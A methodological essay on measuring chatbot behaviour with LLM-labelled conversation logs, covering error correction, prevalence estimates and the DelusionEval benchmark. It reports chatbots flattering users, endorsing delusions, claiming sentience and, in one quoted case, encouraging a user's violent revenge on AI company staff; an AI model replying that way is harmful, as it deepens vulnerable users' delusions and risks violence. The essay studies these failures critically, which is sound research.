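All these methods treat the human labels as correct. If two of three coders must agree before a message counts, the corrected figure estimates how often two of three coders would say the behaviour is present. The usual standard errors also assume that messages are independent. With a few long logs, a team should instead recalculate the estimate many times, each time resampling whole participants rather than single messages, and see how much it varies.

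Correcting a total doesn't identify which labels are wrong, so it cannot fix an analysis that relies on individual labels. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), for instance, correcting for measured error rates did not remove false patterns in labelled forum conversations.

### Rare behaviours

When the model flags only a few hundred messages for a behaviour, people can read them all, as Moore and colleagues did for users' suicidal and violent thoughts. The only remaining uncertainty about the flagged messages is whether the readers judged them correctly.

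Nobody searched the unflagged messages systematically, so the 69 messages confirmed for suicidal thoughts and the 82 for violent thoughts are minimum counts. In the validation sample, the coders read ten unflagged messages for the suicide code and found no misses. On its own, that result is compatible with a miss rate as high as 26%, or about 50,000 missed messages. The real number is surely far lower, but ten messages are too few to show that.

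Reading more unflagged messages reduces uncertainty about the miss rate slowly. If a fraction x of the unflagged messages are misses, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n is (1 − x)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when x is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If someone read 1,000 messages and found no misses, a miss rate of 0.3% would still be plausible. If users wrote half of the messages in these logs, that rate would mean nearly 600 missed messages, compared with 69 confirmed ones. To be reasonably sure that the model had found at least half of the suicidal messages, someone would have to read about 8,500 unflagged messages and find no misses.

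A purely random search is also inefficient because the cases are concentrated in a few people's logs. Only three of the 19 participants had five or more confirmed messages with suicidal thoughts, and two had that many with violent thoughts. Someone who has written once that they want to die may well have written it again in words the model did not detect. A team could read the messages around each confirmed case and sample the other logs more lightly. The team can still estimate the total if it weights the results from each group of messages by the group's size.

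Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, did search unflagged conversations. They studied 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of the team worked. A language model checked each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and three positive answers counted as a flag. Clinicians who did not know the model's answers then read 600 random conversations.

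The clinicians found six cases, and the model had flagged all six. Its recall was therefore 100%, but with so few cases the 95% interval runs from 54% to 100%. The model had also flagged five other conversations, so its precision was 6 of 11.

Across the full set, the model flagged 482 conversations, or 2.4%. Multiplying by the precision gives a corrected prevalence of about 1.3%, close to the 1% that the clinicians found directly. The true figure could be higher because this correction doesn't account for conversations the model missed. There were no misses among 589 unflagged conversations, but the miss rate could still be as high as 0.5%, or about 100 conversations in the full set.

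The company mainly wanted to know whether Ash had told people in danger about crisis services. It had in all six cases. A wider review of flagged conversations found three about self-harm in which it had not. By the rule of three, the 600 random conversations can't exclude a failure rate of 0.5%, which would also be about 100 conversations. The study's other headline figure, 0.38%, is the three known failures divided by 800 flagged conversations, so it isn't a rate for all users' conversations.

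### OpenAI's published rates

The best-known prevalence figures in this field concern behaviours much rarer than that. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October 2025, gave these estimates:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
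| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes suicidal thoughts and implicit signs.

A small percentage of a very large user base is still many people. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied the rates to roughly 800 million weekly users, which gives about 560,000 people a week (0.07%) with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million (0.15%) with signs of suicidal planning.

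At these rates, a false positive rate that would be excellent for most purposes can swamp the real cases. Suppose an annotator catches every real case and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everything else. If OpenAI's estimates were the true rates, a million messages or users would produce:

| What the annotator labels | Real cases | False flags | Flagged share | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages, for psychosis or mania | 100 | 1,000 | 0.11% | 9% |
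| Users, for psychosis or mania | 700 | 999 | 0.17% | 41% |
| Users, for suicidal planning | 1,500 | 999 | 0.25% | 60% |

In the first row, the flagged share is 11 times the true rate. An annotator with the same false positive rate would flag 0.1% of messages even if none showed any sign of psychosis.

OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote, comparing it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company calls the rates initial estimates that may change materially as its definitions and methods develop. It warns that later measurements may not be directly comparable, so a different figure would not necessarily mean that users' behaviour had changed.

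The post does not give a precision, recall or false positive rate for the estimates, or explain whether OpenAI corrected them. If 0.01% is the share of messages that its system flagged, the system's false positive rate must be about 0.01% or lower, far better than in the table. But if the system wrongly counted even 0.05% of unaffected users, 400,000 of the 560,000 people would be false alarms. Missed cases would lower the estimate.

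The post reports that clinicians agreed with each other between 71% and 77% of the time on whether the chatbot's responses were desirable. They weren't judging whether users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal planning, so this figure doesn't measure how reliable the prevalence estimates are.

OpenAI could check for false flags by having clinicians read a few hundred randomly chosen flagged messages. Checking for missed cases would take far more reading. To show that no more than 0.01% of unflagged messages contained signs of psychosis, clinicians would have to read about 30,000 of them and find no such signs. Even then, the system could have missed as many cases as it found.

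## Using the labels in comparisons, sequences and regressions

Researchers usually do more than measure how common a behaviour is. They compare chatbots or groups of users, look at what tends to follow a certain kind of message, and fit regressions, which are formulas that estimate how an outcome changes with one or more other quantities. These results depend on both how many messages the annotator mislabels and which ones.

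### How errors change a comparison

Suppose a behaviour occurs in 10% of chatbot A's messages and 20% of chatbot B's. If the annotator has the same recall and false positive rate for both, its errors shrink the difference:

apparent difference = (recall − false positive rate) × true difference

If the annotator has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 4%, the 10-point difference shrinks to 7.6 points. The chatbots still rank in the correct order, but a small study might fail to detect the difference.

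Differential errors can do more damage. Perhaps chatbot B expresses the behaviour so subtly that the annotator misses more of it, or chatbot A writes a lot of fiction that the annotator takes literally. Apart from the changes listed, recall is 80% and the false positive rate is 4% for both chatbots:

| True rates (A, B) | Change to the annotator | Flagged shares (A, B) | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
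| 10%, 20% | None | 11.6%, 19.2% | B higher by 7.6 points |
| 10%, 20% | Recall of 40% for B | 11.6%, 11.2% | Almost no difference |
| 10%, 20% | False positive rate of 15% for A | 21.5%, 19.2% | A higher by 2.3 points |
| 10%, 10% | False positive rate of 15% for A | 21.5%, 11.6% | A higher by 9.9 points |

In each of the last three rows, the annotator labels about 90% of messages correctly if both chatbots contribute the same number of messages, yet all three comparisons are misleading. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) explains why, using an idea from epidemiology. The bias in a comparison is the difference between the two groups' net errors (false positives minus misses), and overall accuracy does not measure it.

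Labelling errors can also bias regressions. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) explains that an estimated effect is unbiased only if the annotator's errors are unrelated to the explanatory variables, the true outcome and any unmeasured factors that affect both. Different models make different errors, so the estimate can depend on which model labelled the messages.

Sometimes the label defines the groups being compared instead of the outcome, and mislabelling then mixes the groups. Suppose conversations continue for 100 more messages after a romantic message and for 50 after any other. If only half of the flagged messages are really romantic, the average after a flagged message is 75, and the measured difference falls from 50 messages to about 25. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) describes this mixing in studies where models guess people's demographic group from their names. It also warns that with more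 than two groups the bias can go in either direction.

A model's labelling errors don't always differ between groups. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) tested whether a model disagreed with some groups of human raters more than with others. It found no difference on two datasets, but on a third, the model's label differed from the rater's own in 38% of cases for Black raters and in 23 to 30% for raters from other ethnic groups.

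Fang and colleagues advise drawing a separate validation sample from each group that researchers plan to compare. To distinguish a false positive rate of 4% for one chatbot from 15% for another, researchers would need about 110 messages from each chatbot that don't contain the behaviour. Moore and colleagues' random sample had only ten messages per code across all participants.

### How often the conclusion is wrong

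*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often labelling errors change a study's conclusion. It repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets with 18 models, using five to seven prompts per task, and produced 13 million labels.

The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two sets of texts. One was that British Conservative manifestos take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones. They ran every test with the human labels and again with each set of model labels, using the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.05). They treated the results from the human labels as correct.

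| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a difference where there was none | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Missed a real difference | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Reversed a real difference | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Overall rate of wrong conclusions | 31% | 50% | 53% |

The overall error rate gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. By this measure, the best models were wrong about 31% of the time, while the smallest did hardly better than random labelling. Even when GPT-4o correctly found a difference, its estimate of the size was within 10% of the true value in only 2.7% of cases.

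On one task, some labels had an F1 of 93% and still led to wrong conclusions half of the time. These wrong conclusions were most frequent when the p-value was close to 0.05, where a few changed labels can move a result across the threshold.

A dishonest researcher could exploit this variation. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 98.1% of the real differences, at least one combination hid the difference, and for 68.3%, at least one reversed it. When Baumann and colleagues allowed only the seven best models, at least one combination still produced a false difference for 69.7% of the hypotheses with no real one.

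The style of the prompt had surprisingly little effect on the average error rate. Whether the prompt contained examples, and how detailed it was, accounted for less than 1% of the variation that the researchers could explain, and all their factors together explained only 15% of the total. This is compatible with the 94.4%, because a particular wording can still change the result of a particular comparison even if prompt style matters little on average. The analysis also held accuracy constant, so it leaves out any benefit a good prompt has through making the labels more accurate.

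The researchers found no correlation between human agreement on a task and the risk of a wrong conclusion. This is limited evidence that the two are unrelated, because the researchers had removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed. Agreement was therefore perfect on many of the tasks, which left little variation to analyse. The finding does show that using a model can give wrong results even when a task has clear human answers.

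The percentages may not apply to current models, since the best model tested was GPT-4o. The measure is also strict. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.049 and the model's give 0.051, the model's result counts as wrong although the two estimates are almost identical. But Baumann and colleagues report that the error rate stayed substantial even for results far from the significance threshold.

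They recommend that researchers register their models, prompts and tests before labelling and report every combination they try. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) goes further and proposes committing to a model that doesn't exist yet. Searching for a convenient result would be much harder because nobody could try the model in advance, but researchers would still need to check its labels against human ones.

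### Correcting a regression

Design-based supervised learning (DSL), which Egami and colleagues developed, uses human labels to remove the bias from a regression. The team first selects messages for human coders at random and records each message's probability of selection. The probabilities can vary, but none can be zero. The team then trains a statistical model on those messages to predict the human label from the LLM's label and other information, such as the length of the message. Every message in the corpus then gets a corrected label:

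corrected label = prediction + (human label − prediction) / probability of selection

The second part applies only to messages that a person has read. For all others, the corrected label is the prediction. The team then runs the regression on the corrected labels.

Suppose the prediction for a message is 0.6 and the message has a 10% chance of being selected for reading. If nobody reads it, its corrected label is 0.6. If someone reads it, the corrected label is 4.6 for a yes and −5.4 for a no. These values make no sense for a single message, but they are correct on average over all possible samples. The average is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 1 for a message that shows the behaviour, and 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × (−5.4) = 0 for one that doesn't.

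The correction therefore works in large samples no matter how biased the LLM is, if the human labels are right. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) combines several imperfect measurements instead of using human labels. This requires an assumption about how the measurements' errors are related, which is risky when models make the same mistakes.

Confidence-driven inference also selects messages at random for human labelling, but it gives a higher probability of selection to those the LLM is more likely to have labelled wrongly. To estimate that likelihood, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024, *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*) have the LLM label each text and then output a probability that its label is right. As human labels come in, they train a second model to predict the LLM's actual errors from this stated confidence.

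For an average, such as a prevalence, the estimate is the mean over all texts of:

λ × LLM label + (human label − λ × LLM label) / probability of selection

Again, the second part applies only to texts that a person has labelled. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and the method uses the value that gives the most precise estimate. If the LLM's labels are useless, λ is 0 and the estimate uses only the human labels.

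Gligorić and colleagues tested the method on politeness, stance and political bias, and needed at least 25% fewer human labels for the same precision. Their theory assumes that texts are independent, but messages in the same conversation are not. The method could also work poorly on euphemisms for suicide. If the LLM labels a message as unrelated to suicide with high confidence, the message is unlikely to be selected for human coding. Coders will therefore rarely see the euphemisms the LLM misses, and each one they do see will have a very large weight.

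Baumann and colleagues tested both corrections among 21 ways of using human labels. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones left the false positive rate at 30 to 38%. Confidence-driven inference lowered it to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and DSL also reduced it substantially. But with these corrections, the share of real differences missed or reversed was up to 60 percentage points higher than with replacement alone.

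Correcting for labelling errors widens the margins of error, so small differences no longer stand out. This is mostly unavoidable. The uncorrected analysis treats a huge number of doubtful labels as certain, so it finds many differences, both real and false. A team that finds no difference after the correction may have too few human labels to detect one.

The LLM's labels often added nothing. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone led to wrong conclusions in about 20% of cases, fewer on average than with either correction. This doesn't strictly conflict with Gligorić and colleagues' guarantee that the LLM's labels can't make the estimate worse, because that guarantee applies to large samples.

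Later results are more favourable to correction when human labels are scarce. *LUCID* (2026) applied DSL to labelled steps in language models' mathematical reasoning. With 200 expert labels, the typical error of the corrected estimates was less than a seventh of that from the expert labels alone. The errors were equal at about 1,200 labels, and the expert labels alone did slightly better between about 2,900 and 17,000. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that DSL's performance varied between datasets, and that agreement between the model and the experts did not predict this variation.

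Researchers can also get more out of the same labels by keeping the model's probability for each answer instead of only its top answer. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) shows that this choice affects a correction's precision. Moore and colleagues' scores from 0 to 10 contain information that the yes/no labels lack, though the scores aren't probabilities.

Camuffo and colleagues suggest a human-labelled sample of 5 to 10% of the corpus is typically enough. Five percent of Moore and colleagues' logs would be nearly 20,000 messages. The precision of a correction depends mainly on the number of human labels, not on their share of the corpus, so a much smaller sample could be enough for a common code.

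### What follows a message

Moore and colleagues used their labels to study what chatbots say after a user expresses romantic interest. For each such message, they checked whether the chatbot expressed romantic interest at least once in the next three messages. They compared the result with how often this would happen in any three messages:

baseline = 1 − (1 − p)³

Here p is the overall rate of the behaviour. The paper reports that the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest after the user did.

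The caption of their chart calls this figure an odds ratio, which is different from a ratio of probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The annotator flagged about 21.5% of the chatbots' messages for romantic interest, which gives a baseline of 52%. Multiplying that probability by 7.4 would put it above 100%, so the figure can't be a ratio of probabilities. Multiplying the odds by 7.4 gives a probability of about 89%, which means the chatbot was about 1.7 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest. The 3.9 reported for claims of sentience corresponds to a rise from about 56% to 83%.

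The baseline formula treats neighbouring messages as independent. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that this is inaccurate but argue that it can only make the contrast look smaller. They are right on this point, because romantic messages tend to come in runs, so a random stretch of three messages is less likely to contain one than the formula implies. The formula also treats all three messages as the chatbot's, although normally only two of the three after a user's message are. With two, the baseline would be 38%.

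A bigger problem is that all conversations share one baseline. Suppose the chatbot is romantic in 80% of its messages in one conversation, whatever the user has just said, and in none of its messages in another conversation of equal length. The overall rate is 40%. If all the user's romantic messages are in the first conversation, the chatbot's next message is romantic 80% of the time, twice the overall rate, even though the user's messages had no immediate effect. The real logs vary in this way. Romantic interest was flagged in 21.5% of all chatbot messages, but the average across participants was only 9.1%, so the behaviour is concentrated in some of the longer logs.

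A better comparison would use other messages from the same conversation. Researchers could also look at the three messages before the user's declaration. If the chatbot was just as romantic in those messages, the figure reflects a conversation that was already romantic rather than a response to the declaration.

The annotator can also create a link between neighbouring messages. It is given the three previous messages when it labels each one, so if it mistakes a roleplay for a sincere declaration of love, it may make the same mistake about the reply. Suppose it wrongly flags 10% of user messages and 10% of replies, half of these errors come from scenes in which it mislabels both the message and the reply, and the other errors are independent. About 53% of the replies to flagged user messages would then be flagged, compared with 10% of all replies, even if nobody had expressed romantic interest.

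The instruction to use earlier messages only to clarify the target should reduce this effect, but nobody has measured whether it does. Moore and colleagues' coders checked separate messages, which can't show whether errors on a message and its reply occur together. To find out, a team could have one person label each message and another label its reply, or have the model relabel some replies with the user's message hidden.

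Correcting a sequence analysis also requires human labels for neighbouring messages. *LUCID* used human labels for pairs of consecutive reasoning steps. Counts from the uncorrected labels were too high for some transitions and too low for others, and DSL removed about two-thirds of the error in the table of transitions. Allowing for the similarity of steps within the same problem also tripled the standard errors in *LUCID*'s regressions. Moore and colleagues made no such allowance when calculating their intervals for what follows a message, so those intervals are probably much too narrow.

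The same method produced the study's figures on crises. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help within three messages in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. People had confirmed the labels on all the user messages, but the model labelled the replies. In the validation sample, a majority of the human annotators confirmed only three of the ten messages the model had flagged as facilitating self-harm. The 9.9% is about seven cases, few enough that someone could read every reply and replace the estimate with a count.

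### How long the conversation continues

Moore and colleagues also examined whether certain messages come before long conversations. For each code, they fitted this regression to the individual messages:

log(messages remaining) = a + b × (code present) + c × (fraction of the conversation completed)

They found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative position. Claims of sentience were also associated with longer conversations.

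The regression can hardly test whether romantic messages keep people talking, as the wording suggests they do. The number of messages remaining equals the total length multiplied by the fraction still to come, so at the same relative position, a remainder twice as long means a conversation twice as long. For example, 50 messages remain halfway through a conversation of 100, and 100 remain halfway through one of 200. The result therefore mainly shows that romantic messages occur in long conversations, and it would be much the same if romance only developed after hours of talk.

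A more informative analysis would compare conversations by the same user that have reached the same number of messages, to see whether those with a romantic message at that point continue longer. The user's mood or a free evening might still explain both the romance and the length.

Each message also counts as a separate observation, so very long conversations dominate the estimate. The researchers rightly adjusted their margins of error for the similarity of messages from the same participant, but such margins tend to be too small with only 19 participants.

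Random labelling errors would make the association look weaker than it is, but differential errors, whose rate varies with the other variable, could make it look stronger. For example, in a long conversation, a roleplay is more likely to have begun before the three messages that the annotator sees, so the annotator may wrongly flag more lines of fiction as sincere.

Moore and colleagues say in their discussion that their work shows correlations and that researchers still need to establish causes. But they write in their conclusion that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations", a causal claim that the regression doesn't support.

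### Who influences whom

The largest model built on these labels describes how delusions spread between user and chatbot. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) asked whether chatbots draw users further into delusions or merely echo what users already believe. An experiment would be unethical, so they tested whether delusional messages from one side help predict later delusional messages from the other.

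Their model predicts the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that a user's message endorses a delusion:

log-odds = user's baseline + b₁ × chatbot's recent influence + b₂ × user's own recent influence

A matching formula predicts the chatbot's messages. Each flagged message adds 1 to the relevant influence, which then fades at a constant rate:

new influence = e^(−λ) × (old influence + new flagged messages)

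The model updates the influence each time the speaker whose messages it predicts takes a turn. The influence fades faster with a larger λ, and its half-life is ln(2)/λ turns. Each participant has their own baseline, because a single shared baseline can make differences between participants look like influence.

The effects of one flagged message in this table follow from the published average estimates:

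| Influence | Half-life in turns | Odds for the next message | Odds for the one after | Average effect of all earlier messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.46 | × 3.5 | × 1.3 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.81 | × 1.7 | × 1.3 | × 1.5 |
| User on self | 2.40 | × 2.1 | × 1.8 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on itself | 2.52 | × 2.6 | × 2.1 | × 3.0 |

Users affect the chatbot strongly but briefly, while the chatbot's effect on users starts weaker and fades more slowly. The chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages has the largest effect overall, and Mehta and colleagues compare it to a flywheel that keeps the delusion going. Removing the chatbot's influence on users from the statistical model made it fit the labels far worse (likelihood-ratio statistic 2,988, three degrees of freedom), which they take as support for the idea that users and the chatbot influence each other.

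These results depend on the same labels Moore and colleagues used. Both papers report 27,677 user messages and 59,822 chatbot messages that endorse a delusion. Mehta and colleagues report 75% precision and 82% recall for chatbot messages, and 67% and 80% for user messages, but don't give the sample size. These figures and the human coders' kappas of 0.60 and 0.53 match those for the same two codes in Moore and colleagues' validation sample, so they almost certainly come from the same 20 messages per code.

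With 12 flagged messages for each code, the 95% interval for precision is roughly 47 to 91% for chatbot messages and 39 to 86% for user messages. The recall figures are more misleading, because half the messages in each sample were chosen for being flagged. The coders found two misses among only eight unflagged messages for each code. Weighting the results by the number of flagged and unflagged messages in the full logs gives a recall of about 55% for chatbot messages and 33% for user messages. Both estimates are very rough, but the second suggests the annotator may have missed most of the users' delusional messages.

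Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that they model the labels as error-free. Differences in recall between user and chatbot messages could distort their main comparison. For example, a chatbot might only echo a user who would have continued in the same way regardless. If the annotator misses most of the user's delusional messages but catches more of the chatbot's echoes, a flagged echo becomes a good sign of what the user already believed. The echo then helps predict the user's next message, and the model's estimate of the chatbot's influence wrongly includes the user's own persistence.

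Shared context is a second concern. When the annotator labels a user's message, the three messages it sees as context normally include the chatbot's last two. Most of the chatbot's estimated influence on the user falls within those two turns, so the annotator could have created the evidence for mutual influence by letting the chatbot's messages affect the user's labels. The chatbot's estimated influence on itself lasts beyond the context, so shared context alone is a less likely explanation for it. A long stretch of misread fiction, or a topic that both sides stay on, could still produce it, because the model keeps each participant's baseline constant throughout.

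Mehta and colleagues say that prediction over time is weaker evidence of a cause than an experiment. They also suggest testing whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing a delusion, which is sensible whatever the exact size of the effects.

The estimates themselves need a stricter test. People could label unbroken stretches of conversation, and the researchers could then check whether the pattern still appears with those labels. The researchers could also simulate conversations in which the chatbot has no influence, add labelling errors at plausible rates, and check how often the fitted model still shows an influence. Mehta and colleagues plan to release the yes/no labels without the message text, so other researchers could refit the model but not check the labels.

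## Which claims the labels can support

Well-validated labels can show how often chatbots wrote certain things in a set of transcripts. Most readers want to know more, such as whether newer chatbots behave better or whether chatbots make people ill. Answering those questions requires other evidence as well.

### What each claim needs

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour occurs | A person reads the message and enough of the conversation to understand it | A chatbot encouraged a user's wish for revenge |
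| It occurs in a given share of these messages | Human labels for random flagged and unflagged messages, for each code | Chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of their messages |
| Two chatbots or groups differ | The annotator's error rates for each, and similar conversations | GPT-5 flatters users less than GPT-4o |
| It affects a given share of all users | A representative sample of users, and a correction for false flags and misses | 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning |
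| It harms people | A measure of harm, and a comparison that rules out other explanations | Chatbots amplify users' delusions |

These requirements don't all build on one another. An experiment could show that a behaviour harms people without showing how common it is.

Moore and colleagues' evidence is strongest for claims that a behaviour occurs. They quote a user who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and who said he would find a way to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and then, if he still wanted to "burn them", do it with her beside him. Readers can judge that message for themselves, so the claim that chatbots sometimes send such messages doesn't depend on the annotator's error rate.

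How often chatbots did this is much less certain. Human coders rejected most of the flags they checked for this code, and the paper gives two different rates for it after users' violent messages, a third and 17%. The 17% may be a mistake, because the paper's chart gives 16.7% as the rate at which chatbots discouraged violence.

The labels support the 21.2% figure for sentience fairly well for these logs, as long as readers remember how broad the definition is. The claim that chatbots show sycophancy in more than 70% of their messages (more than 80%, according to the paper's introduction) is harder to assess. A message counts as sycophantic if the model flags it for any of six codes, but the coders checked each validation message for only one code. If the model wrongly flagged 5% of messages under each code, and these errors were independent, about 26% of messages with none of the six behaviours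 would still count as sycophantic.

Another published claim contradicts the study's own figures. Moore and colleagues call reflective summaries the most common form of sycophancy, at 36.3% of chatbot messages, but they report higher rates for grand significance (37.5%) and encouragement (65%).

The researchers say they don't have enough data to tell whether GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o, and claim only that GPT-5 still showed sycophancy and delusional content. As far as the logs record, only one participant mainly used GPT-5, so any apparent difference between the models could be a difference between participants.

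Coverage of the study overstates the evidence most when it describes causes. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) says that AI amplifies users' distorted beliefs and leads some people to dangerous actions, and Stanford University (2026) repeats that sentence. Stanford HAI also says there were 19 conversations, but the study covered 4,761 conversations from 19 people. Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, writes that chatbots appeared to stoke delusions, but also quotes Moore's more cautious remark that they "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" the spirals.

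Words like "encourage", "reinforce" and "amplify" can refer either to what a message says or to its effect on the reader, so it is easy to mistake a description of the message for a claim about its effect. The labels record only what the message says, so "You're on the right track" counts as encouragement even if the user ignores it.

### Selection and comparison groups

Moore and colleagues studied self-selected participants and kept only logs with signs of delusion, which they defined by a group of codes that they later counted. One of these codes covers users who imply that the chatbot is sentient, so the finding that all 19 participants did this partly results from how the researchers chose the logs. The finding can't show how common this is among users in general, although one of the paper's headings refers to "many users".

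Researchers need logs from similar people who came to no harm to learn which behaviours set harmful conversations apart. Suppose encouragement appeared in 65% of chatbot messages in the harmful conversations and 62% in the comparison logs, while claims of sentience appeared in 21% and 2%. Encouragement would then be a poor warning sign, even though it was far more common than claims of sentience.

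Both groups should have used the same chatbots in the same months, and for about as long. WildChat would make a poor comparison group, for example, because most of its conversations are very short. The researchers would also need a validation sample from each group, labelled by people who don't know which group a message came from.

Even a well-matched comparison would not establish cause. Someone who is becoming delusional may keep asking a chatbot whether it is alive, and so receive more claims of sentience. Moore and colleagues had no diagnoses or mental health outcomes, and many logs cover only part of a person's chatbot use.

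A company could get much better evidence by giving a more sceptical chatbot to a random group of users first. Labels would show whether the new version behaved differently, and a separate measure, such as a clinical questionnaire, would show whether its users were better off.

Moore and colleagues advise using their tool only for broad statistics or as a filter before people read the messages, which is consistent with these limits. They leave sorting delusional conversations from others to a future classifier, which researchers would have to train and test on larger and more varied data.

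### DelusionEval

Researchers can also use labelled logs to test newer chatbots. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, August 2026) tested 16 models on conversations from 18 of the study's participants.

The researchers cut the conversations into overlapping windows of up to 20 messages and used the existing labels to find windows where a behaviour was especially frequent. GPT-5.1 rated how clearly each window showed the behaviour and how well a reader could follow the window without the rest of the conversation. Eight researchers then read the candidates and kept up to 50 windows for each of 16 codes. This left 589 different windows, some of which they used for more than one code.

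In the test, a model receives the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. GPT-5.1 scores that reply using the Moore study's prompt. The software then discards the reply, puts back the original chatbot's answer and moves on to the user's next message. These are some of the results, as percentages of replies in the windows chosen for each code:

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Ascribes grand significance | Facilitates violence | Discourages self-harm |
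|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 6.7 | 0.7 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.4 | 45.1 | 9.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5 | 18.1 | 23.6 | 3.2 | 16.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 22.3 | 6.0 | 47.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 24.2 | 18.5 | 2.8 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 33.3 | 4.6 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 56.3 | 54.5 | 13.2 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 | 5.7 |
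| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 49.1 | 14.9 | 37.4 |
| Original chatbots | 85.4 | 81.1 | 81.8 | 14.6 | 28.0 |

Newer models were not always better. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo on every harmful behaviour in the table, while GPT-5.4 did far better than both. Model size didn't predict how well a model did either. The small Qwen model endorsed few delusions but discouraged self-harm less often than any other model, so a low rate of harmful replies doesn't make a model safe.

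Letting a model reason at length made little difference. In one example, a large Qwen model wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense" but could be alive within the story. The user wanted to travel the world telling people about the model, and it replied that this was the mission it was born for.

Every model scored lower than the original chatbots on four of the five groups of codes, but this is weak evidence of progress. The researchers had picked windows in which the original replies showed the behaviour unusually often, so new replies would probably show it less often even if they came from the same model. Delusional codes applied to 86.2% of the original replies, 50.3% of GPT-4o's new replies to the same messages, and 15.6% of GPT-5.4's. About half of GPT-5.4's apparent improvement therefore also appears when GPT-4o answers again. The original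 chat app may also have used hidden instructions or memories that the test lacks.

The difference of 34.7 percentage points between GPT-5.4 and the repeated GPT-4o is a better measure of progress. The researchers rightly resampled whole participants to calculate its 95% interval, which runs from 27.7 to 41.6 points. But the windows come mostly from conversations in which GPT-4o had gone wrong, so they may be harder for GPT-4o than for other models.

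A comparison between models also needs the judge's error rate for each one. The main text cites a kappa of 0.566 for Gemini's labels in the earlier study. An appendix gives 0.509 for GPT-5.1, measured against the human labels from that study. The researchers report no human check of GPT-5.1's scores for the new models' replies. They also used a cutoff of five for the four codes about facilitating or discouraging harm, where the earlier study had used nine. The judge's errors alone are unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one between GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, but they could explain the small differences between Claude Opus and Claude Haiku.

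When the researchers put 350 earlier messages before the window, the share of GPT-5.4's replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. This score counts every reply in the window, including replies to messages about something else, although the abstract describes the failures as occurring "when the user expresses suicidal ideation". Only long conversations have 350 earlier messages to add, so the two percentages also come from different sets of windows.

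404 Media describes a study with the opposite pattern, in which the safer models became more cautious as conversations went on. The difference may come from DelusionEval's use of replayed conversations, where roughly half of the added messages are replies from the original chatbot, many of them presumably agreeable. In a live conversation, a cautious model's context would contain its own cautious replies instead.

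The main weakness of replaying fixed conversations is that the user can't react to the new model's replies. If the new model says early on that faster-than-light travel is impossible, the user can't argue, change their mind or leave, because their next message is already written. The test measures how the new model continues a conversation that another chatbot has led astray, even though the new model might never have reached that point itself. This situation is still realistic when a company replaces the model behind its app and people continue their old conversations.

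Most tests, including this one, also query models through an API rather than the app people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the two.

### Simulated users

In *Lost in Delusion* (June 2026), Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues had a language model play the user, so that the user could react to each reply. They based 30 fictional people on features of 40 publicly reported cases. Each simulated user sent 16 messages, starting with casual talk and ending with thoughts of self-harm or of harming others.

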